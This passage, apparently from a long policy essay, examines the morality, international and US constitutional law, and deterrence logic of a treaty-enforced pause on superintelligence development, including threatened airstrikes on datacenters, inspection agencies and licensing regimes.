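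David Gauthier tried to escape the paradox by defending the retaliation. MacIntosh explains in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) that Gauthier held that if it is rational to form an intention, it is also rational to carry it out, even when doing so no longer serves the agent's ends. That is hard to accept when carrying it out means killing millions of people for nothing. David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*. Others kept the principle about intentions and condemned nuclear deterrence altogether. McMahan also opposed nuclear deterrence, but he thought it bizarre to object that the policy corrupts the leaders who hold the intention, when its main victims would be the people who died if it failed.

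The chance of failure also matters in Kavka's argument, which permits only a small risk of having to carry out the threat. That risk might not stay small over a long pause. If there were a 2% chance each year that some country would defy the coalition, the chance of at least one defiance in thirty years would be about 45%.

Lewis pointed out that not every deterrent threat is paradoxical. Nuclear retaliation can't undo the attack that provokes it, but a missile strike on a datacenter can still stop a training run. Someone who thinks the strike would be right when the time came can threaten it with a clear conscience. Yudkowsky seems to be in this position, since he defends the strike itself and doesn't rely on the hope that it would never be needed.

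The paradox returns if the strike would come too late to stop the system from being copied, or would probably set off a nuclear war. The coalition might then want other governments to expect a strike that it ought not to carry out. It could bluff, and McMahan thinks it would be absurd to condemn a deterrent merely because bluffing is deceitful. But Kavka warns that groups that decide things collectively, as a coalition of governments does, may bluff badly.

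### An argument from expected deaths

An example with invented numbers shows why someone might accept a risk of nuclear war. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the members of a treaty backed by force will use force, and a 10% chance that doing so leads to a nuclear war that kills two billion people. The chance of such a war is then 0.5%, which means 10 million expected deaths. Suppose also that the treaty cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80 million expected lives, eight times the expected deaths from nuclear war. The two would be equal if the treaty cut the chance of extinction by only 0.125 percentage points.

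Other guesses about war give very different answers.

| Chance that members use force | Chance that it leads to nuclear war | Expected deaths | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1 million | 0.0125 points |
| 5% | 10% | 10 million | 0.125 points |
| 20% | 30% | 120 million | 1.5 points |

Nobody knows how to measure these probabilities, and people disagree even more about the risk of extinction. Someone who puts that risk at 0.1% must reject the treaty in the 5% case, because eliminating the risk entirely would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 90% would accept the treaty even in the 20% case if it removed a fiftieth of the risk.

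The calculation also depends on the treaty making people safer. It might make them less safe, for instance by leaving only secret projects run by the least careful governments. If there were a 55% chance that the treaty cut the risk by one percentage point and a 45% chance that it added one, the average cut would be 0.1 points, again too little to break even in the 5% case.

Many people would object to adding up the deaths at all. Lazar says that few people, philosophers or not, reason this way. Most also consider whether someone is directly responsible for a death, and whether he intended it or only foresaw it. If each death from the war counted ten times as much as a death that the coalition failed to prevent, the break-even cut would rise from 0.125 to 1.25 points. Perhaps the weight should be less than ten, since the other country would launch the nuclear missiles. But no choice of weights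 addresses the objection of a family in a neutral country that they never agreed to be exposed to the war.

Counting future people, by contrast, lowers the break-even cut. If humanity would otherwise have a trillion descendants, the cut falls to about 0.001 points, too small for anyone to tell whether a policy had achieved it. This calculation leaves out the harm a nuclear war could do to those descendants.

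With stakes that large, a government could use the same reasoning to justify almost anything, including torturing engineers until they revealed where their chips were, or bombing a neutral country's chip factories in case they one day supplied someone violating the treaty. A government convinced that only its own superintelligence could save the world could use it to justify attacking everyone who tried to enforce the pause. Kavka's limits would rule out the torture, because they allow no more than a small risk of doing something inherently evil, but they would not stop a leader who had misjudged the probabilities. Walzer's doubts about such calculations also apply here. Because leaders make these estimates so badly, everyone may be safer if none of them goes to war on the basis of one. The expected-deaths argument still shows that a small risk of nuclear war is not enough by itself to condemn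 the treaty.

### Surveillance and an agency that outgrows its purpose

People who care most about liberty may worry less about the airstrike than about the daily enforcement governments would use to avoid it. Under the MIRI draft, officials would track researchers as well as chips. Some opponents conclude that only a worldwide tyranny could ban superintelligence.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* answers with the history of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky writes that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. Governments then slowed its spread for decades without making everyone on Earth obey the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He adds that the few people who felt personally wronged by a ban on superintelligence would still be alive, though sad and angry.

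This is a good answer for the first years of a pause, when an illegal cluster would cost at least half a million dollars. It gets weaker with time because the number of chips needed to train a given system falls every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. A long pause might force governments to choose between supervising home computers and giving up the ban.

Governments could also use the agency's inspectors, who would be in every large datacenter, to find dissidents or steal trade secrets. The Regulatory Review's *What Makes an Emergency?* describes a similar concern about emergency powers. When President Trump declared an emergency to build a border wall, Senator Marco Rubio worried that a future emergency might be declared over climate change.

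*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, an essay by a writer who dislikes central government, accepts that slowing AI may need a global monitoring body like the one MIRI proposes. It argues that the more urgent the problem, the narrower the body's task should be. Its model for such a body comes from a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which small nations have very different laws and a global government may overrule them only to make sure that people can leave.

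The essay credits the IAEA's success to its narrow task. It argues that if campaigners used the agency to promote feminism in Iran, it would lose its credibility, and Iran would get nuclear weapons without becoming feminist. Its cautionary example is the American federal government, which Franklin Roosevelt expanded during the Great Depression. The essay even calls for supporters of a new global treaty to give up an existing central agency in return, such as the one that pays American pensions.

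The swap makes little sense, since cancelling pensions would not make AI inspectors less dangerous, but the advice about narrow tasks is sound. It would prevent some of the abuses critics fear, such as using chip inspections to enforce unrelated policies. However, an agency with a narrow purpose can still demand wide powers. One whose only job was to prevent superintelligence could claim it needed to read every computer scientist's email. A treaty would therefore have to list what inspectors may do as well as what they are for, and let an independent court stop them if they went further. The essay also concedes that powerful nations can ignore the IAEA, which is a serious drawback in a model for AI, because powerful nations have most of the chips.

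### Cures that come too late

People could also die if a pause delays medical discoveries. The MIRI draft would still allow existing models and specialised medical AI, so it would delay only the discoveries that need a more capable general system.

That loss could be very large. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose, as another invented example, that a safe superintelligence would immediately prevent half of those deaths. Each year of delay would then lead to 30 million more deaths, as many as would be expected from 0.375 percentage points of extinction risk. A ten-year pause would lead to 300 million more deaths, equivalent to 3.75 points, and a thirty-year pause to 900 million, equivalent to 11.25 points. Someone who took the median AI researcher's 5% as the chance of extinction, and counted only people alive today, could not justify a thirty-year pause even if it removed the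 whole risk. A ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it removed more than three quarters of the risk.

Yudkowsky answers that there would be nobody left to cure. A delay loses lives only if the superintelligence would have been safe. At a 90% chance of extinction, the expected loss from waiting therefore shrinks to a tenth, or 90 million lives over thirty years, while removing the danger would save an expected 7.2 billion. Future generations would get the cures even after a delay, so anyone who counts those generations has a much stronger reason to wait.

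None of this would console a woman with two years to live, who might reasonably prefer a 5% risk of extinction to certain death from cancer. But she would also be exposing her children and everyone else to that risk, and most of them are not dying. The same conflict arises between countries. A coalition that threatened a non-party would be deciding how long its own patients and the non-party's had to wait, and the non-party's patients would have had no vote.

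## What international and constitutional law allow

Bombing a datacenter could be illegal even if a coalition believed it was morally right. The basic rule, Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, forbids members "the threat or use of force" against the territory or political independence of any state. North Korea has been a member since 1991, so the rule both protects and restrains it.

Because the Charter bans threats as well as attacks, an ultimatum can be illegal even if nobody fires a missile. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said in an advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), that if using force in a given case would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. One of the Court's examples was a threat meant to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". An order to close a datacenter or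 face an airstrike looks much like that. Advisory opinions aren't binding, but the Court noted that no government, not even those that defended nuclear deterrence, had argued that it could be legal to threaten illegal force.

A country may still announce that it will fight back against an invader, because fighting back would be lawful. But the law has no equivalent of Kavka's solution, in which a government rightly threatens something it would be wrong to do. The ultimatum to North Korea is legal only if the airstrike would be. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three things that can make force lawful: the consent of the state concerned, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence.

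### What the Security Council can authorise

Article 39 of the UN Charter lets the fifteen-member Security Council declare something a threat to the peace. The Council can then order sanctions under Article 41, such as cutting off trade and communications. If it thinks sanctions have failed or would fail, it can take military action under Article 42. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace. In 2014 the Council applied the phrase to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so it could probably apply the phrase to a datacenter.

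Every UN member has agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council could therefore order all countries to stop large training runs, whether or not they had signed an AI treaty. It did something similar in 2004, when it ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. It could also authorise particular states to destroy a datacenter in a country that refused to comply. An airstrike with that authorisation would be lawful enforcement in a sense that a strike by a self-appointed coalition would not.

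A Security Council resolution would be difficult to pass. It needs nine of the fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. Russia could therefore block a resolution that both the United States and China supported.

### Self-defence before an attack

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read those words literally. Others, including Corn and Jensen, also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. The usual test of imminence comes from a dispute that began in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment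 for deliberation".

A training run that might lead to a dangerous system in some later year falls far short of that standard. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States claimed a wider right to act against threats before they had fully formed. Most governments never accepted the claim, and *Predictive defense systems and pre-emptive strikes under international law*, a guide by the law firm ARROWS, describes preventive war as widely considered an act of aggression. The Security Council had already condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

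A looser reading of imminence would help the coalition more. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that lawyers also consider how grave the attack would be and whether there would be another chance to prevent it. The British government later endorsed his approach. On Yudkowsky's view, the last chance to stop a superintelligence comes before anyone switches it on, so a strike during training might meet this looser standard.

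But Bethlehem was still writing about attacks that somebody intends to make. If a laboratory lost control of its system and the system killed everyone, its government would have caused a catastrophe without attacking anybody. Corn and Jensen, who had military and economic rivalry in mind, thought China's actual AI development was extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. The risk of extinction would make the danger much larger, but it would not make that development an armed attack.

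Advocates might also cite the end of the 1996 opinion. The judges split seven to seven, and the Court declined, on the president's casting vote, to decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival was at stake. That leaves open how a state may defend itself in extreme danger, but it doesn't create a right of self-defence where nobody has attacked or is about to.

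International law sometimes excuses a state that breaks a rule to escape a grave and imminent peril. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted this rule of necessity, cites the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside British waters, to burn the oil, and no country protested. This may be the nearest precedent for using an airstrike to limit the harm from an accident. But the wreck was not on any other country's territory, and the Commission does not allow necessity to excuse aggression.

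### What a signature changes

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. That is why the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not bind India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law. If a hundred countries signed an AI treaty that declared large training runs illegal everywhere, a country that stayed out could lawfully ignore it.

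If the coalition frightened that country into signing, the treaty could be void. Article 52 of the Convention voids a treaty obtained by a threat or use of force that violates the Charter. If North Korea joined because the allies had unlawfully threatened to bomb it, its signature would have no legal effect, and the allies could not cite the treaty when they later accused it of cheating. A threat authorised by the Security Council would not void the treaty.

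Economic pressure is legally safer than threats of force. When governments drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a group of developing countries wanted Article 52, which voids treaties obtained by the threat or use of force, to cover economic and political pressure as well. They settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure, and the article remained limited to force. The coalition can therefore refuse to sell chips to non-members until they join without making their signatures void.

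### A party that cheats

If a member state hides 1,000 chips in a warehouse and the others can show that it has seriously breached the treaty, they may suspend their own obligations towards it, for instance by cutting off its supply of chips. They may also take "countermeasures", acts that would normally wrong the other state but are lawful in response to its breach, as long as they don't involve force.

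Sabotage by software might not count as a use of force. Corn and Jensen think most cyber operations, including ones that corrupt training data, fall below that threshold, although many lawyers put Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, above it. Sabotage below the threshold can still break the rule against intervention if it coerces a state over a matter the state is entitled to decide for itself. A state that has signed a treaty limiting its training runs has a much weaker claim to decide about them alone.

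An airstrike is harder to defend. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion that armed reprisals in peacetime are considered unlawful, so members could not bomb the warehouse simply because its owner had broken a promise. They would have to rely on consent. Scher and colleagues say that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force implicit, whereas their draft has each member accept it in writing, which at least gives the coalition's lawyers a text to cite.

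Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent years in advance to an attack that it opposes when the time comes. Under a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to "take action" to preserve Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in 1974, and people still dispute whether "take action" included using force. The African Union's founding treaty is clearer, letting the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only after the members' assembly has decided to. The MIRI draft, by contrast, lets a single member strike without anyone else's approval.

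A government that ordered its air defences to shoot at the bombers would clearly no longer consent to the strike. Its lawyers could also argue that the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties and that states can't contract out of the ban on aggression. A Security Council resolution endorsing the treaty's provisions on force would resolve most of these objections. Without one, a strike on a member that broke the treaty might be lawful, but nobody could be sure. The draft treaty's claim that members may still attack a country after it withdraws is even weaker, because that country has formally revoked its consent.

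### A country that never signed

The coalition can't argue that a state consented to the pause if that state never joined the treaty. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments unless that state has accepted it. If that is true of weapons, it's hard to see how an unwritten rule could limit GPUs.

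The coalition could lawfully refuse to trade, offer the country's engineers jobs elsewhere and take the matter to the Security Council. Whether it could also use sabotage is debatable. States have a general duty not to let activities on their territory damage the environment of other states. One could argue that reckless AI training breaches this duty, which would allow the coalition to take countermeasures. Nobody has tested that argument, and Corn and Jensen thought that in most cases a country's AI research would not entitle others to take them.

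*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) outlines how a government might escalate from spying on a rival's AI project to covert sabotage and then to attacks on datacenters, though it describes such attacks as probably unnecessary. Spying breaks no general rule of international law, but sabotage may, depending on what it destroys and what it is meant to make the rival do. Bombing a non-party's datacenter is illegal unless the Security Council has authorised it or the non-party is attacking another country or about to do so. The ultimatum to North Korea, as Yudkowsky describes it, meets neither condition, so it would be an unlawful threat even if North Korea obeyed at once. To make it lawful, the allies would need new law, most simply a Council resolution that bound North Korea and authorised force if it refused.

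### A country with a veto

Alioto's example of a datacenter in Paris is a harder case than North Korea, because France has a permanent seat on the Security Council. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so France could veto either.

The UN General Assembly resolved in 1950 that it could recommend collective action when a veto blocked the Security Council. But the resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and it would be a stretch to call a training run either. Removing the veto would require a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

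If a permanent member of the Security Council attacked another state, self-defence would still apply. Otherwise, no other state could lawfully bomb it as long as it kept voting against authorisation. If it had joined the treaty, the other parties could invoke its advance consent, although that argument is open to doubt. They could certainly impose their own sanctions and suspend the treaty. Between the United States and China, suspension would probably be the main penalty, since each country knows that if it cheats, the other will start training again.

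### A building full of civilian servers

Even in a lawful war, armies may attack only military objectives. Whether datacenters count became a practical question on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. Another strike soon damaged a third in Bahrain. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps.

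Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (2026) says a datacenter is a legitimate target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies the same test and accepts that a datacenter that serves both soldiers and civilians may be a legitimate target. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concluded that the Iranian attacks were likely war crimes. Just Security was more cautious, because nobody had made public whether any armed forces were using the buildings.

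A strike to prevent superintelligence fits this test poorly. If a company is training a system to design medicines, its datacenter contributes nothing to military action, however dangerous the system may be. The coalition could argue that because it went to war to stop the training, destroying the chips was by definition a military advantage. But by that reasoning, a state could make any building a lawful target by going to war over it.

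The coalition would have a stronger legal case for bombing the datacenter if the host's army was using it or was almost certain to. If the coalition was in doubt, it would have to presume that the building was civilian and could not bomb it. This rule is hard to reconcile with the MIRI draft, which presumes that anyone training above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Even if that presumption is right, it doesn't establish that the building serves an army.

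Lawyers also disagree about buildings that contain both military targets and civilian servers. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as military, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross would count damage to the civilian servers when judging whether an attack is excessive. Under the Red Cross's view, the coalition might have to try disabling the training chips with a cyberattack first, if feasible.

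Few scholars have examined whether anyone could lawfully go to war to stop an AI project. *The Role of AI in Determining Necessity and Proportionality*, an article on AI that helps governments decide whether to use force, notes that legal scholars have mostly studied AI in wars that have already begun. The law might restrain powerful states less than it once did. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026) accuses the Trump administration of no longer even pretending to comply with it. But a coalition that needed foreign bases and the votes of neutral countries would still have practical reasons to want a legal case.

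### Whether Americans have a right to train

A government can enforce a pause at home without military force, but in the United States it would have to win in court. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (Rinehart, 2024) criticizes campaigners for having hardly considered this. It quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who sees a good but untested argument that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, gives a company the right to train a large model on data it has lawfully collected.

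The argument grew out of disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required him to get a licence first. A federal appeals court agreed that his source code was protected speech. In a similar case, *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. If code is speech, a law that forbids running a training program may look like censorship.

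Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, accept part of this. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because people don't use them to communicate. They also note that the Bernstein decision is not binding and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech. Scher is the lead author of the MIRI treaty draft, so he has an interest in finding a pause constitutional, but he and Mark are frank about the weak points.

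Their reasoning favours a pause that limits hardware, because they think such limits fall outside the First Amendment. A cap on computing power applies to a model whether it praises the president or mocks him. A company could reply that the government can silence a newspaper by rationing its paper, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The government could answer that it capped GPUs because of what models might do, and the company would have to persuade judges that the cap was aimed at what models say.

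If judges thought the cap affected speech but ignored its content, the government would have to show that the cap was substantially related to an important interest. Courts have counted highway safety as such an interest. Rules that depend on content, such as a ban on models that explain how to make a virus, face a much harder test, which requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. The government can sometimes meet this test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that a future danger can count as compelling, though they expect judges to find the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons more believable than that of loss of control.

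A ban on research would be the hardest part of the MIRI plan to defend. Stopping people from publishing their findings is a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional unless publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a district court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article said to explain the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. The danger of a hydrogen bomb was already known, and Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for suppressing research because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction.

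They also warn that, if the First Amendment covers AI development, an outright moratorium risks being treated as a prior restraint. A licensing system is safer if it has clear standards and quick decisions, lets applicants go to court and makes the government justify each refusal. A pause might therefore be easier to defend as a licensing law whose conditions nobody could yet meet, though judges might treat a system that never granted a licence as a moratorium.

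Putting the pause in a treaty wouldn't avoid these problems, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that treaties can't override constitutional rights. The government might also owe compensation if it destroyed people's chips. The MIRI draft reduces that risk by letting owners keep their property in supervised datacenters.

### From a licence to a prison sentence

Rinehart, who is sceptical of a pause, and Mark and Scher, who favour strict controls, agree that a pause would require a new law from Congress. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies, to make AI developers report their safety tests, but neither paper finds a clear power in it to stop them from training. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before they decide questions of great economic or political importance, which would surely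 include a halt to frontier AI.

Even with that permission, an agency might be too slow. Once it has drafted a major rule, White House reviewers can take 90 days, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment but can get 180, and a second review can take another 90. If the reviewers used all their time, the process would take between seven months and a year, long enough for developers to release a new generation of models. Congress could shorten the process or waive parts of it.

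Enforcement would probably resemble that of existing licensing systems. Aircraft makers need the Federal Aviation Administration to approve a design and then its manufacture, and a power company needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission to build a reactor and to run it. An AI developer would likewise apply for a licence before a large training run. If it started without one, the agency could order it to stop and fine it for each day it continued. If it still refused, a judge could issue an injunction, hold its executives in contempt if they ignored it, and let marshals switch off the machines.

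Such laws reserve prison for people who break them deliberately. Wilfully running a nuclear reactor without a licence carries up to ten years, and wilfully breaking American export controls, including those on AI chips, carries up to twenty. In 2008, an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software argued that code is speech, but a federal court rejected that defence. Mark and Scher cite his case among several in which courts differed on whether software is speech but agreed that the government's interest was strong enough to justify regulating it.

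## When threats deter and when they lead to war

A company that trains a model without a licence can expect officials to find it and a judge to stop it, but a government that defies an AI treaty may doubt that anyone will stop it, because it has an army and perhaps nuclear weapons. No coalition has threatened an airstrike over AI, and the arguments about whether such a threat would work come mostly from Cold War theories of deterrence.

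The American economist Thomas Schelling shaped much of the thinking about deterrence. A threat can fail because its target doesn't understand what would trigger it or doesn't believe it will be carried out. Schelling pointed out that a threat also needs a promise. A guard who threatens to shoot an intruder unless he stops must also convince him that he won't be shot if he does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) summarizes Schelling's view as requiring a credible threat if an adversary defies the demand and credible restraint if it cooperates.

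The MIRI draft limits what an attacker may do, which is the kind of assurance Schelling meant. But North Korea might find that promise harder to believe than the threat. Its officials have pointed to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and died in 2011 in an uprising that NATO supported from the air.

Schelling also thought it was usually easier to deter someone from starting something than to compel him to stop. A ruler who shuts down a datacenter after an ultimatum has to give in publicly, while one who never builds it can claim he never wanted it. Yudkowsky's ultimatum comes after North Korea has stolen the chips and built the datacenter. The same threat would be more likely to work if a treaty had announced it years earlier.

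### A threat in numbers

Suppose a ruler expects a forbidden datacenter to bring him 100 units of benefit if nobody stops it and to cost him 400 if the coalition destroys it. These numbers, like all the others in this example, are invented. If he complies, he gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the chance that the coalition both finds the datacenter and strikes it, his expected gain from building is:

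100(1 − *p*) − 400*p* = 100 − 500*p*

Building stops paying once *p* is greater than 20%. The coalition could therefore deter him even if he thought it would probably do nothing.

The coalition has to find the datacenter before it can strike. If the chance of finding it is 50%, the threat deters the ruler only if the ruler thinks the chance of a strike after discovery is above 40%, which makes the overall chance of a strike more than 20%.

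Suppose he thinks the datacenter would win him the race to superintelligence, and values that at 10,000. The combined chance of detection and a strike would then have to exceed about 96% to deter him. If the chance of detection is 50%, the combined chance can't exceed 50%, even if he is certain that the coalition would strike whatever it found.

| Gain if nobody stops him | Break-even chance that the coalition finds and strikes | Break-even belief in a strike, if detection is 50% likely | Break-even belief in a strike, if detection is 90% likely |
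|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 50% | 100% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 71% | Impossible | 79% |
| 10,000 | 96% | Impossible | Impossible |

Better inspections help a great deal against a moderately ambitious ruler, but even 90% detection isn't enough to deter one who expects to win 10,000. The coalition could instead threaten something worse. At 50% detection, the threatened loss would have to exceed the 10,000 he expects to win. Bombing one building would cause a much smaller loss. Destroying his government might cause a large enough one, but he would be less likely to believe that threat, and making it would weaken any assurance that the coalition only wanted to stop the training.

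The assurance also affects the calculation. Suppose the ruler with the smaller prize of 100 thinks there is a 20% chance that the coalition will attack him even if he complies, perhaps because it mistakes an ordinary computing centre for a secret project. His expected loss from complying is then 80, and the coalition must raise *p* to 36% to deter him. If he thinks the chance is 40%, *p* must reach 52%, which is impossible if the coalition has only a 50% chance of detecting a violation. A coalition that strikes on weak evidence therefore makes its own threat less effective.

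Real governments don't calculate like this. A cautious ruler might refuse to risk an expensive project even when the odds favoured it, and a frightened one might gamble against the odds.

### What leaders think they would win

The dispute depends heavily on whether leaders see a prize of 100 or of 10,000. Those who expect the larger prize often speak of a "decisive strategic advantage", which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and keep doing so indefinitely. They say it is not at all clear that AI could provide this, partly because a country seeking it would have to escape serious nuclear retaliation. But a government may act on the fear of such an advantage even if the advantage turns out to be impossible.

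Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race stems from the expectation that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. A leader who expected his rivals to catch up within a year would have much less to gain from cheating.

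There is little evidence about what leaders believe. President Trump's enthusiasm for AI and his treasury secretary's wish to stay ahead don't amount to expecting permanent control of the world. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI), reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Yet he estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will come to expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence. Patell and Guest quote research finding that Chinese military researchers already tended to see the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

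A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth and better drones may be easier to deter, because it expects to gain less from AI. It may also find the threat baffling, since it sees no reason anyone would start a war over a datacenter.

Agreement about the danger would affect a ruler's decision far more than small improvements in detection. The ruler in the earlier example, who values victory at 10,000, might count extinction as a loss of 10,000. If he thinks a finished system would have a 25% chance of killing everyone, his expected prize falls to 5,000, and the coalition still needs a combined chance of 93% to deter him. At 50%, his expected prize is zero, so no threat is needed. If the chance of detection is 50%, the threat changes his decision only if his estimate of the extinction risk is between 48% and 50%.

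A ruler who dreaded extinction ten times as much as he wanted to win would give up without any threat if he put the chance of extinction at about 9%. He would not give up at the median AI researcher's estimate of 5%, and the coalition would still need a combined chance of about 92% to stop him.

This suggests that a threat is mostly unnecessary if the target is persuaded that superintelligence is dangerous. Persuading the enforcers would make the threat more believable, because governments terrified of superintelligence have a reason to strike even if doing so hurts them too, and others know it. The threat would be most useful against a few unconvinced rulers who expected to gain only modestly from superintelligence, if the major powers were already afraid of it.

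Fear could also lead a ruler to break the treaty. If he expects a rival to cheat, he weighs the risk of building AI against conquest by the rival or death in the rival's accident, rather than against peace under the treaty, and may decide to take the risk himself. Shared fear leads to restraint only if each side thinks the other will stop. Root (2026) used game-theory models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and likewise found that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Even then, governments would need some way to check on one another.

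### Would plain words prevent a war?

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky gives a separate reason for talking openly about airstrikes. He argues that many wars began because somebody failed to predict what would lead another country to use force. He wants the great powers to tell each other, and every country outside the treaty, that they fear superintelligence more than they fear using their armies to prevent it, so that governments understand this in advance and can avoid a war.

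One of his examples is Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939. He cites the view that Hitler read Britain's warnings himself instead of letting professional diplomats explain them, and mistook their polite language for a willingness to compromise. This view fits the record poorly, because Britain's warnings were explicit. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, publicly promised in March to support Poland. In August he wrote to Hitler that Britain would keep its promise whatever Germany agreed with the Soviet Union. He mentioned the claim that a clearer British position might have prevented war in 1914, and said there would be no such misunderstanding this time.

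Hitler seems to have understood the threat but doubted that Britain would carry it out. He told his generals that his opponents were little worms, and that he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had let him take part of Czechoslovakia. His foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, a former ambassador in London, encouraged him to think that Britain would not fight. Hitler did postpone the invasion for several days after Britain signed an alliance with Poland and Italy said it was not ready for war. Historians still disagree about whether he miscalculated or was willing to fight Britain anyway. Either way, a better record of keeping promises would probably have helped more than plainer wording.

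Yudkowsky's other example, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, supports him better. A week before the invasion, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam that the United States took no position on Arab border disputes such as Iraq's with Kuwait. She urged a peaceful settlement but did not threaten war, and no treaty obliged the United States to defend Kuwait. Many writers have concluded that Saddam thought he could invade safely. Others doubt that Glaspie's words had much influence on him. Tariq Aziz, his foreign minister, later denied that Iraq had taken her words as permission, and Iraqi records captured in 2003 show that Saddam had long regarded the United States as hostile.

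Even a clear threat can fail, as it did in the months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The UN Security Council authorised force unless Iraq left by 15 January 1991, and the United States sent about half a million troops to the region. The threat was unusually clear, but Saddam stayed, and the war began within two days of the deadline. Schelling might have expected this, because the threat required Saddam to give up in public what he had already taken.

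There is also a case for leaving threats vague. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. No rival seems willing to test that threshold. A precise limit encourages people to go right up to it. For AI chips, this drawback is small as long as the limit is low. If the treaty allows 16 chips outside supervised datacenters, little harm is done even if every laboratory keeps exactly 16, and nobody has to guess what would provoke an attack.

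### The risk of brinkmanship

Schelling saw that a government can threaten a war it would never deliberately start. It can take steps that raise the chance of an accidental war and count on the other side to back down first. This is called brinkmanship, and the term describes Yudkowsky's proposal in TIME that nuclear-armed allies run some risk of a nuclear exchange.

His critics ask readers to imagine that China gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, and threatened to bomb the datacenters if it refused. American leaders would suspect a bluff. They would also fear that giving in would bring another ultimatum the following year, from China or from someone who had seen the first one work. They might speed up their research in the hope that AI could help defend them, and move their chips somewhere harder to hit. At the deadline, China would have to back down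 or attack a nuclear power.

A treaty would remove some of these difficulties. A country can more easily accept a limit that also binds the countries making the threat, and a narrow written demand gives it less reason to fear further demands. A nuclear power that refused to join would still be in the same position as the United States in the example.

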